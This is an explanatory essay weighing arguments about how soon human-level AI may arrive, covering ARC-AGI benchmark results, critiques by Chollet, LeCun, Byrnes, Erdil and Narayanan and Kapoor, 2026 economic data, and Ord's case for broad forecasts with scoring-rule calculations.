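### Chollet on learning new skills from few examples

François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. Enough training data can give a machine almost any skill, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He thinks pretraining gives a model a vast store of patterns and procedures, which it retrieves and blends. A new problem requires building a new procedure from a handful of examples, and enlarging the store doesn't teach a model to do that.

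In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Over the next five years, scaling up pretraining barely helped, as he had expected. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% after reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length. Anyone who had taken the earlier low scores as a limit on systems built from language models was wrong.

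The harder ARC-AGI-2 was mostly solved in less than two years. In the 2025 contest, which drew 1,455 teams, the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%. Progress was also possible without scale, since a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the contest's public leaderboard.

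ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan a way to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions they take. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% at launch.

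In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of their attempts for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often worked out what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. They also dropped correct ideas and kept wrong ones. In July, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

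Astra was also efficient. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96% of the levels Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the staff had expected even an AI that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person. The people who had studied the question most closely had made a clear prediction about how AI would fall short, and it proved wrong within six months. However, Astra's best run cost about $19,000, enough to pay the foundation's human testers for more than a thousand attempts.

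Scores on the games depend heavily on what information a model can retain. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets long.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
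| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 solved all six once it could keep and condense its reasoning. So some of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting caused by the test setup. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while the standard setup is better for comparing companies. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

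The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and it does not think Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation's next test, which it plans to release in early 2027, will require players to come up with new ideas. Models may well do badly on it at first, because success on one ARC test has often not carried over to the next. In November 2026, for example, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

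The foundation said from the start that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard. But to be consistent, people who cited the low scores as evidence that language models can't learn new skills efficiently should accept the high scores as evidence that they can, at least within a bounded game.

### LeCun on modeling the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how the world will change and how an action would affect it. Text carries little of this knowledge because people rarely write down what everyone can see. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, or around 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

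LeCun proposes training systems on video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. He has since left Meta and founded a company to build such systems.

He also has a mathematical argument against any system that writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

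$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate e of 0.1% per token, the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token answer almost no chance. But o1 did better on coding problems when it reasoned for longer, whereas the formula implies it should have done worse. The formula assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, but a model that reasons at length can notice an error and go back to fix it. The argument still has some force where a model has no way to check its work.

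LeCun's claim about the physical world is harder to test. GPT-4 quickly refuted his 2022 claim about the object on a moving table. Astra went further in the ARC games, where it recorded the objects, their positions and the rules that governed them in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial that let it run code, it played a maze game with moving guards, and wrote one program to model their patrols and another to check its predictions against what it saw. That is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very simple world. A kitchen, unlike a game, has no fixed list of rules. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists learning from video as a problem on which its author thinks language models have made no progress.

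Even if LeCun is right about video, the gap might not matter much for human-level AI as defined here, which covers cognitive work. Office jobs such as accounting require very little physics, so a system that can't load a dishwasher could still do most of them, unless all common sense depends on physical experience. LeCun leans toward that view, but the progress of models trained mainly on text has made it less plausible.

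### Patel and Byrnes on learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main obstacle was continual learning, or keeping and building on what one learns on the job. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. They did some tasks passably but never got better. A new employee may be less able than the model on the first day but far more useful after six months, because they remember corrections, learn what their boss likes and notice their own mistakes.

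A language model can't improve through practice as a person does, because its parameters stay fixed after release. Anything it learns from a user has to fit in its context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first try.

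Until he changed his mind in November 2026, Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Many people would expect longer timelines from a skeptic.

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate what people write, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an imitator can't become a continual learner. When someone spends a year mastering a new field, their brain changes, and each change makes the next step possible. A model with fixed parameters would have to get the same effect from a longer and longer context alone. Byrnes expects language models to struggle with jobs that depend on a lot of interconnected knowledge that is not on the internet, such as the history and quirks of one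 company's software.

In a debate about this argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader pointed out that models do learn from experience during reinforcement learning, and that developers then freeze the parameters before release. If so, developers might close the gap by changing this practice, without a new kind of system. Byrnes has said he believes that nobody can turn this later training into real continual learning, but his argument does not include that claim. Another reader suggested a commercial reason for the delay. A company's customized copy of a model would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months.

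The speed of learning also matters. If a person learns a task after seeing it five or ten times, an AI that learns a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations. No manager would want to train it, even though it could learn continually.

Of the gaps that critics have named, this one has the least evidence against it. The ARC results bear on it only in part. Astra learned each game as it played, and both its notes and its retained reasoning helped. So a model with fixed parameters can learn something new and use it, if the material is compact enough to write down. But a game involves much less to learn than a job, and the results don't show how well a model would retain a thousand small corrections over six months.

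### Can developers add what is missing?

Todd replies to such critics that researchers have repeatedly found a new method when an old one was yielding less. The record on Chollet's tests fits that pattern, since reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better memory produced gains that larger pretraining runs had not. Outsiders can't rule out that some company also changed its models' architecture, but the gains came quickly and from several developers, so if a new architecture was necessary, it can't have been very hard to find.

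In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Todd extends this reply to tasks whose results are hard to check. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on them, although research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly. He also thinks developers could find much more efficient learning algorithms in as little as a year, because a computer can probably check whether a new algorithm works. That is plausible for an algorithm that learns a known task from less data, but less so for one that learns a job over six months, because a proper test would take months.

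Critics can respond that adding parts to a language model concedes their point, and in one sense it does, since a system with memory, tools and heavy reinforcement learning is more than a scaled-up GPT-3. But few people who expect human-level AI soon still claim that larger pretraining runs would be enough, so most could agree with the 76% in the AAAI survey without changing their forecasts. Aschenbrenner counted on removing models' handicaps, and only one of Todd's four drivers is pretraining.

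### From "not by scaling alone" to "not soon"

Suppose the critics are right, and human-level AI needs something as new as the language model itself was. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander, argues that this could still happen soon. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but not language models. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017. To estimate the wait for another advance of the same size, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many again. If a years have passed since the last such advance, a common version of the rule gives the chance of another within t years as

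$$P = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

| Size of the advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer (a = 9) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning (a = 16) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander stresses the early figures, and he is right that a 25% chance within three to five years is no reason to ignore AGI. But the same rule gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 or 48 years. He expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI is starting to help them. He also thinks a new method would spread fast. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies already have the computers.

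Alexander expects companies to stay with language models as long as scaling works, then try the alternatives researchers already have. This assumes one of those alternatives is good enough. Chollet has complained that the industry's enthusiasm for language models starved other research. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". If he is right, there may be fewer promising alternatives than Alexander hopes.

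A rough calculation shows how much the critics' premise should change a forecast. Take someone who is 80% sure that current methods, even with the usual improvements, will not be enough. If they are enough, this person gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they aren't, Lindy's law gives a 31% chance of an advance as big as the transformer in those four years:

$$0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.31 \approx 0.37$$

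The advance might be the wrong one, or take time to develop. Halving the 31% to allow for that lowers the total to about 24%. The inputs are invented, but they show that strong doubts about language models can more than halve the chance of early arrival and still leave it around one in four.

To conclude that human-level AI is not near, a critic also needs a reason to think that replacing language models will take a long time. The best reason would be that several separate advances are missing. If human-level AI needs two advances as big as the transformer, one after the other and each with a 31% chance of arriving within four years, the chance of getting both in that time is below 10%. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If each needs its own breakthrough,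 human-level AI is probably decades away. But the problems may not be separate. The ARC-AGI-3 games require exploring, modeling an environment, setting goals and planning all together, and between May and September 2026 the best models went from failing at these games to succeeding.

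## The case that human-level AI is decades away

Someone can expect developers to reach human-level AI with roughly today's methods and still think it will take decades. Two claims might support this view, and people often confuse them. The first is that the abilities will take decades to build. The second is that AI will take decades to change the world, however fast its abilities improve. Only the first contradicts the case for human-level AI within a few years. A person who accepts the second could still expect an AI able to do any office job by 2029, in an economy that doesn't reorganize around it until 2050.

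Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue for slow abilities. They forecast AI progress at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, and they expect AI to cause explosive economic growth eventually. In 2025 Patel asked them on his podcast when an AI could replace a remote worker at literally everything. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said a few years sooner. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at about 30%, so even this forecast left a lot of room for early arrival. (He gave new figures in November 2026.)

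### Abilities that evolution refined

Erdil relies heavily on Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks people find easiest are often the hardest to automate. The usual explanation is that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing, moving and pursuing goals in a changing environment, so natural selection had time to make brains very good at those things. It had almost no time to improve our algebra, so a machine can beat us at algebra without being especially good at it.

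In a 2025 discussion between Erdil and Barnett (Matthew Barnett was then his colleague at Epoch AI), Erdil suggested a way to tell which abilities evolution has refined, which is to look at how much people differ. A middling club chess player has a rating of about 1200, and a world champion about 2800. Under the rating formula, the club player's expected score per game is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2800 - 1200)/400}} = \frac{1}{10{,}001}$$

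or about one point in 10,000 games. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times as much compute to cross that gap. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap suggests that evolution never selected for chess. People differ much less at sprinting, or at assembling flat-pack furniture, which was Barnett's example. If this is right, the abilities that nearly everyone has will look unimpressive and be hard to build.

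Erdil thinks agency is one of them, meaning the ability to carry out a long plan and adapt it when circumstances change. His example was Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. The model had been trained on many guides to the game and could explain how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it spent days stuck there itself. Most jobs depend on this kind of competence, and Erdil thinks people overlook that because they describe a job by its most visible task. For a travel agent that task is booking flights, but an AI that can book a flight can't yet do the rest of the job.

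Erdil concedes that the rule about human differences has exceptions. Ordinary conversation is a major exception, since nearly everyone can do it, yet language models learned it before they were any good at advanced math. Physical skills matter little for cognitive work, but agency matters a lot, so Erdil's forecast depends on agency staying difficult for AI.

### What each advance cost in compute

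Besiroglu estimates how many major abilities AI still lacks and how much compute it will take to gain them. Over roughly the decade before 2025, the compute used to train the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. He counts about three big advances in that period: playing complex games, using language, and the abstract reasoning needed for math and code. That is about one advance for every thousandfold increase in compute. Before AI can do all remote work, it might still need several more abilities, such as staying coherent over very long projects, acting independently, and matching people at understanding images and sound.

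If three abilities are missing and each requires as large an increase in computing power as the earlier ones did, developers need another nine orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought they had three or four left before data centers, power plants and chip factories would take up a sizable share of world output. At the fourfold yearly growth that Todd reported, developers would use those up in five to seven years and gain one of the three abilities. The other five or six orders of magnitude would take 33 to 40 years at the best historical pace of Moore's law. The calculation is crude, and both men give earlier dates, but it explains how someone can be impressed by recent progress and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

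Three advances are too few to establish how much compute each one requires. Compute, research effort and time all increased together, so the same history also fits a rule of one advance every three years, as Besiroglu noted. At that rate, three more would arrive by about 2034. The number of missing abilities is also a guess, and staying coherent and acting independently may turn out to be the same problem.

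Patel objected that the latest advances had taken little extra compute. Turning a pretrained model into a useful chatbot took about 1% more, and teaching it to reason seemed to take a similarly small amount. Besiroglu replied that reasoning only looked easy in hindsight. Nobody could have built a reasoning model in 2015, because it required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text and many improvements in efficiency. He expected agency to take years of work and then look simple in hindsight too. Patel thought things were different now that developers had a pretrained model to build on. Erdil answered that DeepMind's game-playing systems had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, but had worked poorly when researchers tried to apply them to math.

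One thing Besiroglu said would change his mind is an AI that could finish an arbitrary new game from the online store Steam, with no guides or earlier versions to learn from. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close, because those games were new to it and had no instructions. But they are small, whereas a Steam game can take a person dozens of hours. Models have also gone from getting stuck in Mount Moon to completing some software tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. Agency has improved much faster than Erdil's argument suggested, and anyone who found the argument persuasive in 2025 should now expect human-level AI sooner than they did then. The argument could still hold for projects that last months.

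### How two colleagues came to differ by twenty years

Erdil and Barnett agreed about most of the evidence. Both expected AI to change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work rather than brilliant research. Both had also noticed that AI agents handled simple tasks badly. When Barnett tried to get Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to do routine tasks, it read the same content over and over because it couldn't navigate to the next page.

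Erdil and Barnett then gave median dates for US or world economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett was also only 70% to 80% sure that AI would push growth above 30% a year, even if it matched people at everything and cost little to run.

AI's abilities were so uneven that the evidence could support either date. In five years, models had gone from programming worse than almost any human programmer to competing with the best in the world, but their agency had improved only a little. Erdil saw no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, so he expected a long wait. Someone who expects agency to improve rapidly, as math and programming did, once developers find a good way to train it will arrive at a date closer to Barnett's.

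Barnett also asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way". Before studying AI, Erdil would have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, against Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's four. When he spoke to Barnett, he gave about 30 years for a similar milestone, and in his article that spring he gave about 20. A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

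$$P_{\text{today}} = \mathbb{E}\,[P_{\text{later}}]$$

Erdil said he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. That is reasonable, since two or three revisions in the same direction could be chance. But those revisions are a reason to treat his 2045 forecast as a loose estimate, and the same goes for dates from anyone whose forecasts keep moving in one direction.

### Erdil's revenue trend

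No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil uses revenue instead. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplies this by four to get a world total of about $30 trillion, then lowers it to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs. Spending on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 was about $100 billion. Revenue would have to grow 200-fold, or double between seven and eight times, to match the wages for all that work.

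Slower growth along the way makes a huge difference to the date. The table takes the first doubling to last one year.

| Growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 years |
| Falls by 30% | 26 years |
| Falls by half (revenue rises by the same amount each year) | 127 years |

Erdil thinks something like the middle row is most plausible. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He also doubts that AI researchers could prevent a slowdown by themselves, because their experiments would need more chips and data.

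Erdil's other calculation compares chips with brains. He estimates that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the world's brains do nearly 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, as many as four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil's natural guess is that AI work will overtake human work when AI's computing power passes humanity's.

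However, automating remote work only requires matching the people who do it. If 500 million people do such work for a quarter of their hours, matching them would take about 30 times Nvidia's 2024 total, compared with 2,000 times for all of humanity. The estimate for a single brain is also very uncertain. And both of Erdil's calculations estimate when AI will do most remote work, but AI might be able to do any remote job years before anyone has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

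### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect the change to be slow because researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using those products, and firms, laws and habits have to adapt. Each stage moves at its own speed. Narayanan's example, in slides for the World Bank, is that language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals create simple apps, and that this might one day lead to software tailored to each person.

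The later stages can take a very long time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost. They also think popular figures exaggerate how fast people are adopting AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but many of them were just curious, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Among US doctors, the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

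Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Prospect describes two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Hospital software for predicting sepsis often failed in real use, and self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road. But both examples show that doing well in tests is different from doing the job, which is a point about ability rather than adoption. The hospitals had adopted the software or were trying to, and it didn't work well enough. Self-driving cars were late largely because they couldn't yet drive safely everywhere. Air traffic control is a better example of slow adoption, because the technology works and institutions are holding it back.

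### Software engineers in 2026

Software is a good test of the argument because AI is unusually capable there and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. They think AI has taken over much of the building but has barely changed the other two parts.

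They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software. That is about what simple arithmetic predicts. If coding takes up a share f of a developer's time and AI makes it eight times faster, total output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/8}$$

This equals 1.3 when f, the share of time developers spend coding, is about 26%. That figure is plausible, since studies from before coding agents put the share anywhere from 9% to 61%. But eight times as many lines of code doesn't necessarily mean eight times the speed. Even instant coding would raise output by only about a third if the other 74% of the work took as long as before.

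The main question is whether people will keep making decisions and taking responsibility for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these tasks resist automation for reasons other than AI's limited abilities. But they also say that today's AI is too unreliable for a company to release important code without people testing and understanding it, which is a limit on ability. If developers fix this unreliability, the case for keeping people involved will depend on law and what society wants. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can and should insist on human accountability. It might, but a company whose competitors had stopped checking every change would be under pressure to stop too.

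Narayanan and Kapoor have somewhat changed their position on self-improving AI. In 2025 they said the field was nowhere close to AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and gave the subject little space, though they admitted in a footnote that such AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that researchers should take the possibility seriously (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He said their framework applies "unless and until" something like self-improving AI causes a sharp break with the past. He still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

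The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it will, the work of deciding and checking offers people no lasting protection. To build this ability, theahura suggests paying people to record themselves doing a task and training the next model on the recordings. That might work for tasks with many similar examples, but it would be harder for a decision that a company makes once and whose result it learns two years later.

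### The economy in autumn 2026

Both sides find support in the economic figures from autumn 2026. People who expect slow change point to GDP and productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money was spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the total was about 0.6%. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

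People who expect fast change point to revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at about $100 billion by July. In 2023 Erdil said that leading AI companies might make $30 billion or $100 billion a year within ten years. He told Barnett that his most informative mistake was probably being too pessimistic about revenue, so by his own standard the 2026 figures matter a great deal.

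They don't settle the question, though. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. That could be the start of the expected slowdown, but growth of 47% a quarter still means more than quadrupling in a year. Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion of revenue at OpenAI wouldn't surprise him much, but that about $500 billion would change his view considerably.

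The revenue and productivity figures are also compatible. Revenue of $100 billion is 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays for work people could do remotely. Even if customers got value worth three times what they paid, AI would be adding value equal to only 1.5% of those wages. An effect of that size, spread over many countries and several years, could be growing very quickly and still be hard to find in one country's productivity statistics.

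Hiring data are harder to interpret. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that companies never made and suggests AI as a possible cause. Those who expect human-level AI soon can see this as AI starting to replace office workers, while Narayanan and Kapoor can see it as the gradual adjustment they predicted, in which AI reduces jobs through slower hiring rather than mass layoffs. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of US software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

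The timing makes it unlikely that AI caused the whole white-collar gap. April 2023 was one month after GPT-4 came out, and the agents of that time could do almost no office work. Companies may have stopped hiring because they had overhired during the pandemic, or because they expected AI to improve. In a survey of executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they were using. Cuts made in anticipation are evidence of what managers expect AI to do.

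### Does slow adoption show that AI can't do the work?

If companies aren't using AI for a job, that is some evidence that it can't do the job, and the evidence gets stronger the longer adoption stays low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a new model can or can't do a certain kind of work. If it can't, companies won't hand the work over. If it can, there might still be a 90% chance that few companies have done so after a year, because they have to test the model, negotiate contracts and retrain staff. Seeing little adoption after a year should then lower this person's probability that the model can do the work from 50% to only 47%. If a capable model had just a 30% chance of still being little used after ten years, seeing little adoption by then should lower the probability from 50% to 23%.

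So slow adoption is weak evidence about a model's abilities when the model is new, and becomes much stronger as the model ages. But developers release new models every few months, so nobody will ever have ten years of experience with the latest one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. They wrote in 2025 that disappointment with GPT-5 gave people no new reason to agree with them, because the two of them expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. For the same reason, slow effects aren't evidence that human-level AI is not near.

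Fast adoption is also weak evidence that human-level AI is near. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers find its models useful, but companies also spend huge sums on databases and spreadsheets. A model that does a quarter of a programmer's work very well could earn its developer a lot of money even if it were far from being able to do the rest.

Adoption could also affect ability by determining how much money and data developers have. Scaling is expensive, and investors will pay for it only while they expect revenue to follow. Training AI in some skills may also require records of real work, which developers can get only if companies let AI take part in it. If companies adopt AI slowly enough, the spending could stop before developers reach human-level AI. The slow effects that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would then contribute to the slow growth in ability that Erdil predicts. In 2026,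 however, revenue was rising faster than Erdil had predicted and helping to pay for more compute.

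## The charge that both sides are overconfident

The charge is that confident forecasts on both sides depend on things nobody knows. A forecaster who is almost certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 has to know roughly what today's models lack and that developers can supply it in time. One who says progress will stall has to know that nobody will soon find a way past the obstacle. One who is sure that human-level AI is decades away has to know that the remaining advances are many or slow. On this view, all three should spread their probability over many more years.

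The charge of overconfidence applies to people who think the other camps are almost certainly wrong. A forecaster can have an early or late median without being overconfident. Erdil, for instance, had a median of 2045 but gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord makes the charge in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026. He argues that people should have broad timelines, which spread substantial probability over many years, rather than short or long ones.

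His main reason is that well-informed people continue to disagree. Anyone who gives a narrow range must think that those who disagree are very unlikely to see the question more clearly. But if two people know equally much and reason equally well, each should expect the other to see it more clearly about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

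Ord also points out that many experts have broad forecasts. Epoch AI collected leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Thousands of AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave intervals running from years to centuries, and their timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. Anyone who had a narrow range around the old date was overconfident, and there could be more surprises of that size in either direction.

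Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines by its effects on the world. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from roughly 2029 to 2126, or three to a hundred years after he wrote. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

His best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people who expect AI to advance very quickly. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential terms:

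| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Ending January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord imagines a smart policymaker hearing all this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. But it understates the forecast, because a 63% chance within two presidential terms is a strong claim, and a government would have a lot to do if it believed that.

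### What overconfidence costs

The logarithmic scoring rule is a common way to measure how much a forecaster loses by being too sure. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of p, the penalty is

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if it happens,} \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. Pretraining loss uses the same formula to score a language model on the token that came next. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

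| Stated chance of AGI by a given date | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032 and another gives it 20%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the first does better by 0.22. If it does, the first does worse by 5.30, about 24 times as much. Let q be the true chance, meaning the probability that the evidence really supports. The two forecasters have the same expected penalty when

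$$0.222\,(1-q) = 5.298\,q, \qquad q \approx 0.04$$

So a forecast of 0.1% beats a forecast of 20% only if the true chance is below about 4%. At about 4% they tie, even though 20% is five times too high and 0.1% is forty times too low.

Now suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 50%. The first does better by 0.64 if AGI arrives in time and worse by 2.30 if it doesn't. They break even when

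$$0.642\,q = 2.303\,(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.78$$

The bold forecast is better only if the true chance is above about 78%.

These thresholds depend on the scoring rule. The Brier score, another common rule, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome. Its break-even point is always halfway between the two forecasts, which would be about 10% in the first example and 72.5% in the second. The logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain forecasts more heavily when they are wrong. That suits this question, because a 0.1% chance and a 4% chance of AGI by 2032 would justify very different amounts of preparation.

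Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to giving AGI zero probability. It states the prediction flatly, adds that AGI will not be imminent by then either, and gives no probability.

### "Essentially no chance"

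In October 2025 a writer on the same forum saw "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years. The writer put the probability at significantly less than 0.1% and was more than 95% sure of that figure. The writer argued that language models were bad at acting as agents, had done little for the economy and would soon run short of data. The writer expected a better kind of AI to replace them eventually, but thought it "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI within seven years, even if someone discovered it soon.

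An AI safety researcher who also doubted that language models would lead to AGI objected to this last step. The researcher pointed out that in 2018, when language models were an obscure research topic, a description of what they would do by 2025 would have sounded extremely unlikely too. The researcher thought that the chance of a new method getting from obscurity to AGI in seven years should start somewhere near 50%, and would not have replied if the post had said "under 20%".

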